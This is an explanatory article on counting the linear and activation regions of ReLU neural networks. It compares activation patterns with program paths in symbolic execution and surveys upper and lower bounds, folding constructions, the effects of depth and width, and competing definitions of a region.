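# Counting the linear regions of neural networks, compared with counting program paths

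## How a ReLU network corresponds to a branching program

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small arithmetic units called neurons. Training adjusts the numbers inside these units until the function performs some task well enough, such as recognising handwritten digits. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As a result, the space of all possible inputs divides into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and on each piece the network computes a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

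Programs with if-statements behave similarly. Each input takes one route through the tests, and all inputs that take the same route undergo the same sequence of operations. Computer scientists have developed methods for reasoning about programs route by route since the mid-1970s, and in the late 2010s some began applying them to ReLU networks. This approach is appealing because a finite list of pieces, each with a formula that a spreadsheet could evaluate, seems to describe everything a network can do. Whether anyone can write out such a list, and whether it would be worth reading, depends on how many pieces there are and how much one learns from each.

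### Paths through an ordinary program

Two if-statements are enough to introduce the vocabulary. Watson and McCabe (1996), in *Structured Testing*, a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give a fragment of this form. Its imagined author wanted it to leave the variable a unchanged, so it contains an error:

```
if condition1:  a = a + 1
if condition2:  a = a - 1
```

Suppose that the program reads a number x, that condition1 is x > 0 and that condition2 is x > 10. Each if-statement is a branch with two outcomes. A program path is one sequence of branch outcomes from input to output, and its path condition is the set of constraints that an input must satisfy to follow it. Two branches give 2 × 2 = 4 paths:

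| Outcomes | Path condition | Effect on a |
|---|---|---|
| false, false | x ≤ 0 | unchanged |
| true, false | 0 < x ≤ 10 | goes up by 1 |
| true, true | x > 10 | unchanged |
| false, true | x ≤ 0 and x > 10 | none, since no such x exists |

A path is feasible if at least one input follows it. Here three paths are feasible, and the path "false, true" is infeasible because no number is both at most 0 and above 10. Detecting this requires checking the two conditions together.

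Symbolic execution finds which paths through a program are feasible and what happens on each. It runs the program on a symbol that stands for any value, instead of on a specific value such as x = 7. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. For each path, the tool keeps a formula that records the branch outcomes so far and a table that expresses each variable in terms of the input symbols. An assignment updates the table. At a branch, the tool copies its state, adds the condition to one copy's formula and its negation to the other's, and continues with both. A constraint solver, software that searches for values satisfying a formula, then determines whether any input follows each path.

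One example is a short function of two integers, a and b, that fails on certain inputs. Each integer can take 2^32 values, so random tests are unlikely to hit a failure. But the function has only three paths, and only one of them can fail, when a ≠ 0, b = 0 and 2(a + b) − 4 = 0. Given these conditions, a constraint solver returns a = 2, b = 0.

This works because the function is tiny. Each additional if-statement can double the number of paths, which is known as path explosion. Thirty if-statements in a row can give 2^30 paths, a little over a billion. Loops are worse because a program may repeat them any number of times. Watson and McCabe note that most programs with a loop have a potentially infinite number of paths. Baldoni and colleagues consider exhaustive symbolic execution unlikely to scale beyond small applications.

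Analysts of ordinary software therefore rarely enumerate all paths. Many testers use branch coverage, which requires only that every branch takes each of its outcomes at least once. For the fragment above, two tests suffice, say x = −5 and x = 20, but both leave the variable a unchanged and miss the error. Watson and McCabe propose a stricter standard, which is to test a set of basis paths. They record each path as a row of numbers saying how often it takes each outcome, and they test enough paths that sums and differences of the tested rows yield every other row. A program with p two-way branches needs p + 1 such paths. The fragment needs three, so a tester must also try something like x = 5, which exposes the error. The row for the infeasible path "false, true" is the row for "false, false" plus the row for "true, true" minus the row for "true, false".

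For thirty if-statements, the basis has 31 paths instead of a billion. Adding and subtracting basis paths reproduces the branches that any other path takes, but not what the program computes along it. If a program with two if-statements fails only when both conditions hold, a tester can choose three basis paths that leave out that combination and so miss the failure.

Symbolic execution tools also often explore only some of a program's paths. In one common approach, the tool runs the program on a chosen input, collects the path condition along the way and negates one of its constraints. A solver then finds an input that satisfies the altered condition, and this input should take a new path. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of security applications, describes tools that concentrate on paths likely to reach vulnerable code. *Empc* (2025) presents a tool that picks a small set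 of paths covering the program's graph and looks for a replacement when one is infeasible. Partial exploration can still be quite useful. According to Baldoni and colleagues, symbolic execution found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing (feeding a program malformed files) uncovered during the development of Windows 7, and other techniques had missed these bugs.

### From neurons to if-statements

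A neuron receives some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products together with a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then outputs ReLU(z), and it is on if z > 0 and off otherwise. A layer is a group of neurons that all take the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs to the next layer. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and outputs the weighted sums themselves. Training determines the weights and biases. After that they stay fixed, and only the input varies.

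Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the observation that a typical network has no branching, so that symbolic execution seems to have nothing to work on. Their remedy is to rewrite max(0, z) as "if z > 0 return z, else return 0". A neuron then becomes a few lines of code, roughly these:

```
z = b
for each input i:  z = z + w[i] * x[i]
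if z > 0:  h = z
else:      h = 0
```

The loop that computes a neuron's weighted sum always runs once per input, whatever the input values are, so a programmer can replace it with one long sum. The resulting program has no loops, and each neuron contributes one branch. *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* (Schlüter and Nolte, 2022) gives translation rules in which successive layers become successive blocks of code, a layer's weighted sums become an assignment, and its ReLUs become if-statements. It also describes two ways to write the code for a layer of n neurons. A single case distinction needs 2^n mutually exclusive cases, whereas going neuron by neuron takes n two-way branches. The second version is shorter but has the same number of paths.

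A network with N ReLU neurons thus becomes a loop-free program with N branches and at most 2^N paths. The activation pattern for a given input records which neurons are on and which are off, and can be written as a string of N ones and zeros. In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022) equate an activation pattern with a path through the translated program. They also give perhaps the smallest network with an infeasible path. It has one input and two neurons without biases, one with weight w and the other with weight −w. For any input, the two weighted sums have opposite signs or are both zero, so the neurons are never on together. In their tests, only about 1% of the 2^N patterns were feasible.

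Work in other fields describes ReLU the same way. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026), a paper in programming-language theory, uses ReLU as a sample program with two branches. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) expresses the function as a constraint that either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z ≥ 0 and the output is z. Both alternatives hold at z = 0, but both give 0. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) notes that inputs with identical activation patterns follow the same computational path.

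A ReLU network and its corresponding branching program compute the same function, but not through the same machine instructions. The program's if-statements are a way to interpret the network's arithmetic. Graphics processors evaluate a whole layer at once as a matrix multiplication followed by many maximum operations. This near-absence of control flow is part of what makes networks fast, as Schlüter and Nolte remark.

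### A function with two neurons

A network small enough to work through by hand is

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

It has one input and two neurons. Both neurons have weight 1; the first has bias 0 and the second has bias −0.5. The output layer multiplies their outputs by 2 and −4 and adds the results. As a program:

```
if x > 0:        h1 = x
else:            h1 = 0
if x - 0.5 > 0:  h2 = x - 0.5
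else:            h2 = 0
return 2*h1 - 4*h2
```

There are two branches and therefore four conceivable activation patterns:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Path condition | Formula for T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < x ≤ 0.5 | 2x |
| on | on | x > 0.5 | 2x − 4(x − 0.5) = 2 − 2x |
| off | on | x ≤ 0 and x > 0.5 | 2 − 4x, which no input ever reaches |

The second neuron cannot be on while the first is off, because any number above 0.5 is also above 0. So three of the four patterns are feasible, and T consists of three straight pieces. It is flat up to 0, rises to 1 at x = 0.5, and falls from there on. The inputs 0.25 and 0.75 both give 0.5, but by different formulas.

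Drawn as a decision tree, the program first tests x > 0. If that test fails, x > 0.5 must fail too. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, call such a redundant test vacuous and delete it, which here leaves a tree with two tests and three leaves. They apply the same method to whole networks. The resulting structure has an inequality at each fork and an affine function at each leaf, and it gives the same output as the network on every input.

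T simplifies a function from *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016). The original applies one more ReLU to the output, which keeps it at 0 beyond x = 1 instead of letting it go negative. This third neuron doubles the number of conceivable patterns to eight but raises the number of feasible ones from three to four, because the only change it adds is its own switch-off at x = 1.

### Why each pattern gives one affine function and a convex region

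What happened with T happens in every ReLU network. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU has nothing left to decide: it multiplies its z by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, write this with matrices. Let W be the matrix of a layer's weights, b the vector of its biases and D the matrix that has the layer's ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Under the fixed pattern the layer maps its input y to

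D(Wy + b) = (DW)y + Db

which is an affine function of y. Feeding one affine function into another gives a third, since W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). However many layers there are, the network therefore reduces to f(x) = Mx + c, with one matrix M and one vector c for the whole pattern. For T with both neurons on, M is 2·1 + (−4)·1 = −2 and c is (−4)·(−0.5) = 2, as in the table.

The path conditions simplify in the same way. A first-layer neuron is on when a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant is positive. This is a linear inequality, so it holds on one side of a flat boundary. For a second-layer neuron, z depends on the first layer's outputs, which are affine functions of x as long as the first layer's pattern is fixed. Its condition is therefore also a linear inequality in x, and the same argument applies to each later layer. An activation region is the set of inputs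 that share one activation pattern, so it consists of the inputs that satisfy all N inequalities for that pattern.

Such a set is convex, which means that the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside it. At any point on the segment between x and y, an affine function g takes a value between g(x) and g(y), so an inequality on g that holds at both ends holds along the whole segment. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove this in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* and note that it also holds for any piecewise linear activation function.

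The path conditions of a ReLU network are easier to handle than those of most software because they contain only linear inequalities. Ordinary programs multiply variables together, call outside code and follow pointers, and Baldoni and colleagues list non-linear arithmetic as a major obstacle for solvers. An analyst can check whether a given path through a ReLU network is feasible by solving a linear program, which means optimising a linear function under linear constraints. Fast methods exist for this, but the number of paths makes the overall analysis difficult.

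Schlüter and Nolte give an example network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, four neurons in the first layer and three in the second. The corresponding program has seven if-statements and therefore 2^7 = 128 conceivable paths. The first layer computes the ReLU of x₁ + 2x₂, of x₁ − 2x₂, and of the negatives of these two expressions. Its boundaries are two lines through the origin, which cut the plane into four sectors. One neuron in the second layer adds up the four outputs and subtracts 2. In the right-hand sector its z is 2x₁ − 2, so it switches at x₁ = 1. In the upper sector its z is 4x₂ − 2, so it switches at x₂ = 0.5. Across all four sectors, its boundary is a rectangle with corners at (±1, ±0.5). The boundary is straight within each sector and bends where two sectors meet. Hanin and Rolnick call such a boundary a bent hyperplane.

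Working through the remaining conditions gives 13 patterns that cover some area of the plane. The other 115 occur nowhere or only on the dividing lines.

A linear region is a connected piece of input space on which the network computes one affine function. It may combine several activation regions, because neighbouring activation patterns sometimes yield the same affine function.

In the example, the two lines divide the rectangle into four activation regions. All three neurons of the second layer are off throughout the rectangle and the output is 0, so these four activation regions form one linear region. The network therefore has 13 activation regions and 10 linear regions. A linear region must also be connected. Telgarsky's version of T equals 0 both below 0 and above 1, and these two stretches count as separate linear regions because they are not connected. Hanin and Rolnick show that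 there are never more linear regions than activation regions, and that the two numbers are close for typical weights. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) finds several non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use.

### The terms side by side

| Program | ReLU network |
|---|---|
| if-statement | neuron with its ReLU |
| outcome of a branch | neuron on or off |
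| program path | activation pattern |
| path condition | linear inequalities that define the activation region |
| feasible path | pattern that at least one input produces |
| inputs that follow one path | activation region |
| computation along the path | affine function Mx + c |
| path explosion | up to 2^N patterns for N neurons |

Researchers also use "path" to mean a route through the network's connections, from one input through one neuron in each layer to one output. Gopinath and colleagues use both senses in the same paper, and *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines a path as any connected set of hidden neurons. A program path determines whether each neuron in the network is active, and the same program path can leave many routes with all their neurons active.

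Alexandr and Montúfar give an example with three inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and three outputs. In their activation pattern, all three neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second are on. There are then 3 × 2 = 6 routes from any input to any output on which every neuron is on. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the six products gives that input's coefficient in that output, so all six routes contribute to the affine function of a single program path. The number of routes also grows differently from the number of activation patterns. With all its neurons on, this network has nine routes between a given input and a given output, while its six hidden neurons allow up to 2^6 = 64 activation patterns. In T, for x > 0.5, one program path contains two routes with products 2 and −4, which sum to the slope of −2.

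## The largest number of regions a network can have

A network with N neurons has 2^N activation patterns, but many of them are infeasible, so 2^N is only a loose upper bound on the number of regions. The true maximum also depends on the number of inputs and the sizes of the layers. Researchers derive upper bounds by working out how many pieces flat boundaries can cut a space into, and lower bounds by choosing weights by hand to build networks with as many regions as possible. Most of the upper bounds are on the number of activation regions, but they also hold for linear regions, since a network never has more linear regions than activation regions.

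### One hidden layer

A neuron in the first layer switches where its weighted sum is zero. This boundary is a point with one input, a line with two and a plane with three, and in general it is called a hyperplane. A layer of n neurons produces an arrangement of n hyperplanes, and the cells between them are the activation regions.

We can find the largest number of regions by adding the hyperplanes one at a time. In the plane, where the hyperplanes are lines, the first line makes two regions, and a second line that crosses it makes four. A third line crosses the other two at two points, which divide it into three stretches, and each stretch splits one region in two. That gives 4 + 3 = 7 regions. A fourth line adds four more, making 11. A line adds fewer regions if it is parallel to another or passes through an existing crossing point. Lines that avoid both are in general position.

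The argument is the same in d dimensions. The earlier n − 1 hyperplanes cut the new hyperplane into cells, and each of these cells splits one existing region. Since the new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, the maximum r(n, d) satisfies

r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1)

and the solution is

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j objects out of n. Machine-learning papers usually credit this formula to Zaslavsky, who published it in 1975, although *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) traces the bound to a 1943 result by R. C. Buck. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) offers a way to remember it: there is one cell for every object in the arrangement, including the whole space. Three lines in a plane have 1 plane, 3 lines and 3 crossing points, hence 7 cells.

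The formula behaves very differently depending on whether neurons or inputs are more numerous. These are the maxima for a single layer of 20 neurons:

| Inputs | Regions at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 = 2^20 |

If n is at most d, the sum includes every C(n, j) and equals 2^n, so all patterns are feasible. With at least as many inputs as neurons, one can set each neuron's weighted sum independently of the others. If n is much larger than d, the last term dominates and the count is close to n^d/d!. For 100 neurons and two inputs, the exact maximum is 5,051 and the approximation gives 5,000.

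Even for a single layer, the number of inputs affects whether the regions can be enumerated. A layer of 1,000 neurons with two inputs has at most 500,501 regions, which a computer can easily store. A layer of only 100 neurons that reads a 28 by 28 image (784 inputs) can have 2^100 regions, or about 10^30. A single hidden layer typically reaches these maximums, because hyperplanes with random directions and offsets are almost certainly in general position.

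### Deeper layers cut the regions again

Within one region of the first layer, each second-layer neuron has a flat boundary, so the second layer can cut that region at most as often as n₂ hyperplanes can. Multiplying the maxima layer by layer gives the product bound

r(n₁, d) · r(n₂, d) · … · r(n_L, d)

for a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n₁, …, n_L neurons. In a version from 2017, Montúfar replaced d in each factor by the smallest width up to that layer, if that is smaller. For two inputs and two layers of three neurons, the product is 7 × 7 = 49, compared with 2^6 = 64 patterns.

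*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) lowered this bound by accounting for the neurons that are off. If only one first-layer neuron is on, only one number in the layer's output varies, so all second-layer boundaries in that region are parallel. Three parallel lines make four pieces instead of seven. If every first-layer neuron is off, the output is constant and later layers cannot cut the region.

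In the example, the three lines of the first layer enclose a triangle. Suppose that each neuron is on along the triangle's side of its line. The second layer can then produce at most the following:

| First-layer regions | Neurons on in each | Pieces per region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the triangle | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 regions beyond an edge | 2 | 7 | 21 |
| 3 regions beyond a corner | 1 | 4 | 12 |

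The sum is 40. If all three neurons are instead off inside the triangle, the seven regions have 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 neurons on, and the same reasoning gives 1 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 7 = 34. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (Hinz and van de Geer, 2018) uses a layer with this distribution to introduce its method. The method tracks, layer by layer, how many regions have outputs of each dimension.

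The theorem of Serra and colleagues covers the most favourable case for any network. The number of regions is at most the sum of

C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L)

over all lists of whole numbers j₁, …, j_L in which each j_l is at least 0 and at most d, at most n_l, and at most n_k − j_k for every earlier layer k. In an earlier layer, j_k represents the number of neurons that are off. For the example, j₁ = 0 contributes 1 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 7, j₁ = 1 contributes 3 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 21, and j₁ = 2 contributes 3 × (1 + 3) = 12. The total is again 40.

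Serra and colleagues prove that some network attains their bound when there is one hidden layer, but not in general. To reach 40, the same three second-layer neurons would have to cut each of the seven regions into as many pieces as possible. They also illustrate a network with two inputs and three layers of two neurons, which has 20 regions. For this architecture, the theorem's bound is 30 and the product bound is 64.

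*On the Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Holstermann, 2023) tightens these bounds by counting more carefully how many neurons can be on. With two inputs and two layers of four neurons, both the product bound and Serra's formula give 11 × 11 = 121. Reaching 121 would require at least two neurons to be on in each of the 11 first-layer regions. But four lines in general position have eight unbounded regions, which form four opposite pairs. The neurons that are on in one region of a pair are off in the other, and only three pairs can have two neurons on in each region. At least one region therefore has at most one neuron on, and the second layer can cut it into at most five pieces. This lowers the bound to 10 × 11 + 5 = 115.

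A much simpler bound holds along a straight line. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, show that any straight segment through input space crosses at most

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_L + 1)

pieces. On each piece, a neuron's weighted sum is an affine function of the position along the segment, so it passes through zero at most once. A layer of n neurons therefore makes at most n cuts in each piece it receives. The number of inputs does not appear. Two layers of three neurons allow at most 16 pieces along any segment, whether the input is a pair of numbers or an image.

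### How folding produces exponentially many pieces

The upper bound grows exponentially with depth, but it takes an example to show that a network can have exponentially many regions. One can be built from the earlier two-neuron function, T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5). On [0, 1] its graph is a tent, so T maps each half of the interval onto the whole interval, like folding a strip of paper in the middle and stretching it to its original length.

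Feeding T's output into a second copy of T repeats the fold:

| Input | T(T(x)) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 4x |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 − 4x |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 4x − 2 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 4 − 4x |

The second copy's tent shape appears twice, once forwards and once backwards. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give 2^k pieces on [0, 1] and a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) peaks. The network needs only two neurons per copy, because the output weights 2 and −4 merge into the weights of the next layer. Ten copies therefore use 20 neurons and give 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons gives at most 21.

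The same function as a program is a short loop:

```
repeat 10 times:
    if x <= 0.5:  x = 2*x
    else:         x = 2 - 2*x
```

Each layer of the network corresponds to one pass of the loop. Unrolling the loop repeats its body ten times, which gives ten if-statements and 2^10 = 1,024 program paths. All of these paths are feasible for inputs between 0 and 1, because x can again take any value in that range after each pass. This is an extreme case of path explosion, but the loop describes the function far better than a list of 1,024 formulas would.

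*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), Telgarsky's earlier paper on these functions, includes a lemma that shows how width and depth differ. Adding two functions with k and l pieces, as a network does with the outputs of neurons in the same layer, gives at most k + l pieces, while composing them, as successive layers do, can give k times l.

The bound for straight lines also shows how many neurons a given number of pieces requires. Qi and colleagues derive that a ReLU network with L hidden layers needs at least L(Q^(1/L) − 1) neurons to produce Q pieces along a line. For 1,024 pieces this gives:

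| Hidden layers | Neurons at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 |

For networks with one input, Serra and colleagues show that the product of the (width + 1) factors is the exact maximum if every layer has at least three neurons. A network with 62 neurons in two layers, or 15 neurons in five layers, can therefore reach 1,024 pieces. The figure for ten layers cannot be reached, because it would require layers of a single neuron, which cannot fold their input.

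Layers of two neurons also fall short of the product. Each layer can produce three pieces, but the function it computes changes direction at most once, so it folds the line into only two overlapping parts. Holstermann proves that k such layers have at most 2^(k+1) − 1 pieces, compared with a product of 3^k. For one input and a fixed number of neurons, he finds that layers of three give the most pieces, with one or two layers of two at the end if the number of neurons is not divisible by three. Twenty neurons arranged this way can produce 12,288 pieces.

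### Folding with several inputs

In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues extended folding to any number of inputs. For example, replacing x₁ and x₂ by their absolute values folds the plane along both axes and lays its four quadrants on top of each other. Any cut that a later layer makes in the folded plane then appears four times in the original plane.

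Their construction divides the n neurons of a layer into d groups, one for each input. A group of p neurons folds its coordinate into p segments, where p is n/d rounded down, written ⌊n/d⌋. Together the groups map p^d small cubes onto a single cube. All layers except the last do this, and the last cuts the final cube as finely as Zaslavsky's formula allows. The maximum number of linear regions is therefore at least

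⌊n₁/d⌋^d · ⌊n₂/d⌋^d · … · ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋^d · r(n_L, d)

if every layer has at least d neurons. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio had obtained a weaker version in 2013, without the exponents d, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) recounts. Serra and colleagues later increased each factor from ⌊n/d⌋ to ⌊n/d⌋ + 1 for layers of at least 3d neurons. Their folds leave no piece constant, so every piece remains available for further folding.

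With two inputs and 18 neurons, the bounds compare as follows:

| Architecture and bound | Regions |
|---|---|
| One layer of 18, exact maximum | 172 |
| Three layers of 6, lower bound from 2013 | 198 |
| Three layers of 6, lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues | 1,782 |
| Three layers of 6, lower bound of Serra and colleagues | 5,632 |
| Three layers of 6, upper bound of Serra and colleagues | 10,648 |
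| 2^18 patterns | 262,144 |

The exact maximum for three layers of six therefore lies between 5,632 and 10,648. Hinz and van de Geer report that, for fixed numbers of inputs d and layers L, the product bound exceeds the 2014 lower bound by a factor of at most e^(d(L−1)) once the layers are wide enough. Both bounds grow like n^(dL) for layers of n neurons, which is polynomial in the width and exponential in the depth.

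Telgarsky used piece counts to show that some deep networks have no good shallow approximation. A function with few pieces can cross the height 1/2 only a few times, so it must miss most teeth of a sawtooth function with many pieces. As Holstermann restates the theorem, for every k there is a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that differs by at least 1/64 on average, over the unit interval or cube, from every network with k layers and at most 2^k neurons. The theorem is of little use for k below 13, because the deep network then has more neurons than the shallow ones. Holstermann's own version, for one input, applies to smaller networks. It implies that some network with 25 layers of three neurons differs by at least 1/9 on average from every five-layer network with fewer than 80 neurons per layer.

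### Many pieces, few of them free to choose

A network that can produce a function with a million pieces cannot necessarily produce every such function. Ten layers of three neurons and one input can produce 4^10 = 1,048,576 pieces, but have only 118 weights and biases. Specifying m connected straight pieces takes 2m numbers: m − 1 breakpoints, m slopes and one height. The 118 weights and biases are therefore too few to produce every function with more than 59 pieces. Holstermann proves that the network can produce every function with up to 12. Beyond that, many pieces have to be stretched or reflected copies of others, which is why Montúfar and colleagues describe depth as a way to reuse computations.

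Networks with two neurons per layer can have exponentially many pieces, yet there is a function with only three pieces that they cannot compute, regardless of depth. Holstermann gives this example, which rises, falls and rises again without limit. The maximum number of regions therefore limits how long a complete list of regions could be, but doesn't measure how much independent information the list would contain.

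### How noise destroys the sawtooth

The sawtooth also depends on precise weights. A version of Telgarsky's network makes 2^n teeth with 3n + 4 neurons. When Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the pieces disappeared.

The composed T shows how this can happen. Each copy must reach height 1 for the next one to fold the full interval. If every copy reaches only 0.9, ten copies have 628 pieces on [0, 1] instead of 1,024. If every copy reaches only 0.5, the second neuron of each later layer never turns on, so there are still only two pieces however many layers follow.

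Montúfar and colleagues point out that every linear region has some volume, so a sufficiently small change to the weights cannot eliminate any of them. Networks with very many regions are therefore not isolated exceptions, and random weights within a bounded range have a positive chance of producing one. But the change may have to be very small. With ten copies of T, each piece is less than a thousandth wide, and an error in an early layer passes through all the later folds. Hanin and Rolnick conclude that weights that produce close to the maximum number of regions are numerically unstable, and typical networks have far fewer regions.

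The sawtooth also needs large weights in total. If we multiply the absolute weights along each route through the ten copies and add the products, we get 6^10, or about 60 million. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) studies classes of functions that include every network with such a total of at most 1, provided its first-layer weights are suitably limited. For ReLU, the paper's bound on how well these functions can fit random noise grows only with the square root of the depth, so extra layers add much less when the weights have to stay small.

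### When one layer can have more regions than several

Folding gives depth an advantage when a network has few inputs, but with many inputs a shallow network can have the higher maximum. Serra and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many inputs as neurons in total, one layer has a higher maximum than several equal layers with the same total number of neurons. The single layer can then realise all 2^N on/off patterns of its N neurons. In a deep network, some first-layer neurons are off in most regions, which limits how many pieces later layers can divide those regions into.

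With at least six inputs and six neurons, the differences are already clear:

| Layers | Regions at most |
|---|---|
| 6 | 64 |
| 4, then 2 | 57 |
| 3, then 3 | 42 |
| 2, then 4 | 22 |

A narrow layer near the input lowers the maximum number of regions more than one near the output, because no later layer can restore a lost dimension. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect. For example, if the first layer has only one neuron, all later boundaries are parallel.

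The disadvantage of depth grows as layers are added. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the maximum number of regions for a deep network divided by the maximum for a shallow one tends to zero. For networks with n inputs and n neurons per layer, where n is odd, Hinz and van de Geer found that the upper bound grows by a factor of roughly 2^(n−1) with each added layer, half the growth implied by 2^N.

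Image networks can still have far too many regions to enumerate. A single layer of 60 neurons with 784 inputs can have 2^60 regions, about 10^18. If the same neurons are split into two layers of 30, the upper bound is about 55% of that.

### Recent results on depth

The comparisons so far hold the number of neurons fixed, but a network's size in memory depends on its weights. A layer of n neurons that follows another layer of n neurons requires n² weights. Su and Liu (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions*, therefore fix the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers T, and allow at most Λ weights and biases. They show that the maximum number of linear regions then grows in proportion to

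Λ^(d⌈T/2⌉)

where ⌈T/2⌉ is T/2 rounded up. This is a sharp result, with upper and lower bounds of the same order.

The rounding arises because the number of regions grows with the product of the widths, raised to the power d, but the budget limits the product of any two neighbouring widths. The best design therefore alternates wide and narrow layers, so only about half of the layers can be wide. In this comparison, going from one hidden layer to two does not change the growth rate, while adding a third squares it. Depth still increases the number of regions, but less steadily than counts per neuron suggest.

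Su and Liu find that the maximum number of regions grows faster for piecewise linear Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which place an adjustable function of one variable on every connection. With T layers, the maximum grows like Λ^(dT) because every layer contributes fully.

Another question is whether deep networks can compute functions that shallower networks of any width cannot. Researchers already knew that log₂(d + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, are enough to compute every continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs, and a 2021 conjecture held that some of these functions need that many.

 

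*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that two hidden layers are always enough, and with three or more inputs, one is sometimes too few. The proof reduces the problem to computing the maximum of several numbers, then builds that maximum from two-layer pieces.

Two hidden layers can therefore reproduce any deep network exactly, but sometimes only with many more neurons. Forty copies of T use 80 neurons and produce 2^40 pieces on [0, 1]. By the bound of Qi and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers needs at least 2 × (2^20 − 1) neurons, about 2.1 million, to produce as many pieces.

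## How the regions of a given network are counted

A trained network has a definite number of regions because its weights are fixed. Several algorithms can count them exactly for small networks, but researchers do not all count the same thing.

### Six definitions of a region

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman compared 22 papers and found six definitions that are not equivalent. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, they illustrate the differences with the function

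f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x))

It equals 0 in the upper left quadrant, −x in the wedge between the positive vertical axis and the diagonal y = x, and −y everywhere else. Their network for this function has two hidden layers of three neurons. Seven activation patterns occur:

| Inputs | Pattern (first layer, second layer) | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 and y > 0 | 010 110 | 0 |
| x > 0 and y > x | 110 110 | −x |
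| x > 0 and 0 < y ≤ x | 110 010 | −y |
| x > 0 and y < 0 | 101 001 | −y |
| x ≤ 0 and y < 0 | 001 001 | −y |
| x > 0 and y = 0 | 100 000 | 0 |
| x ≤ 0 and y = 0 | 000 000 | 0 |

Depending on the definition, the network has three, four, five or seven regions:

| Name | What counts as one region | Regions here |
|---|---|---|
| Affine region | all inputs with the same formula, connected or not | 3 |
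| Closed connected region | a connected set with one formula, including its boundary | 3 |
| Open connected region | a connected set with one formula, without its boundary | 3 |
| Convex region | one piece of the smallest division into convex pieces with one formula each | 4 |
| Proper activation region | all inputs with the same pattern, if they fill some area or volume | 5 |
| Activation region | all inputs with the same pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |

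The area where f = −y consists of the lower half-plane and a wedge above it. This area is not convex, so covering it takes two convex pieces, and the network's boundaries cut it into three. The last two patterns occur only on half-lines. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the six numbers come in this order for every network, although some may be equal.

The three definitions that agree here give different counts for some other functions. Telgarsky's version of T is 0 on two separate intervals, so it has three affine regions but four connected ones. The function max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y) is 0 on two opposite quadrants, which touch only at the origin. The quadrants form one connected region if their boundaries are included and two if they are not.

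Activation regions correspond to combinations of branch outcomes in a program, and affine regions correspond to distinct results. Watson and McCabe's fragment with two if-statements has three feasible paths but only two results, since the variable either stays the same or goes up by 1. Rewriting a program can change its number of paths without changing what it computes. Likewise, adding two neurons whose effects cancel can create new activation regions, but it leaves the first four counts in the table unchanged because they depend only on the function. Testing every combination of branches requires the activation regions, but linear or affine regions are enough to describe the function.

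The distinctions are easy to get wrong. One published algorithm was meant to find closed connected regions, but Stargalla and colleagues show that, with a small correction, it works for open ones instead. An earlier version of their paper contained an incorrect lemma about open regions. ChatGPT found the error while they were using it to proofread.

### Cutting a line layer by layer

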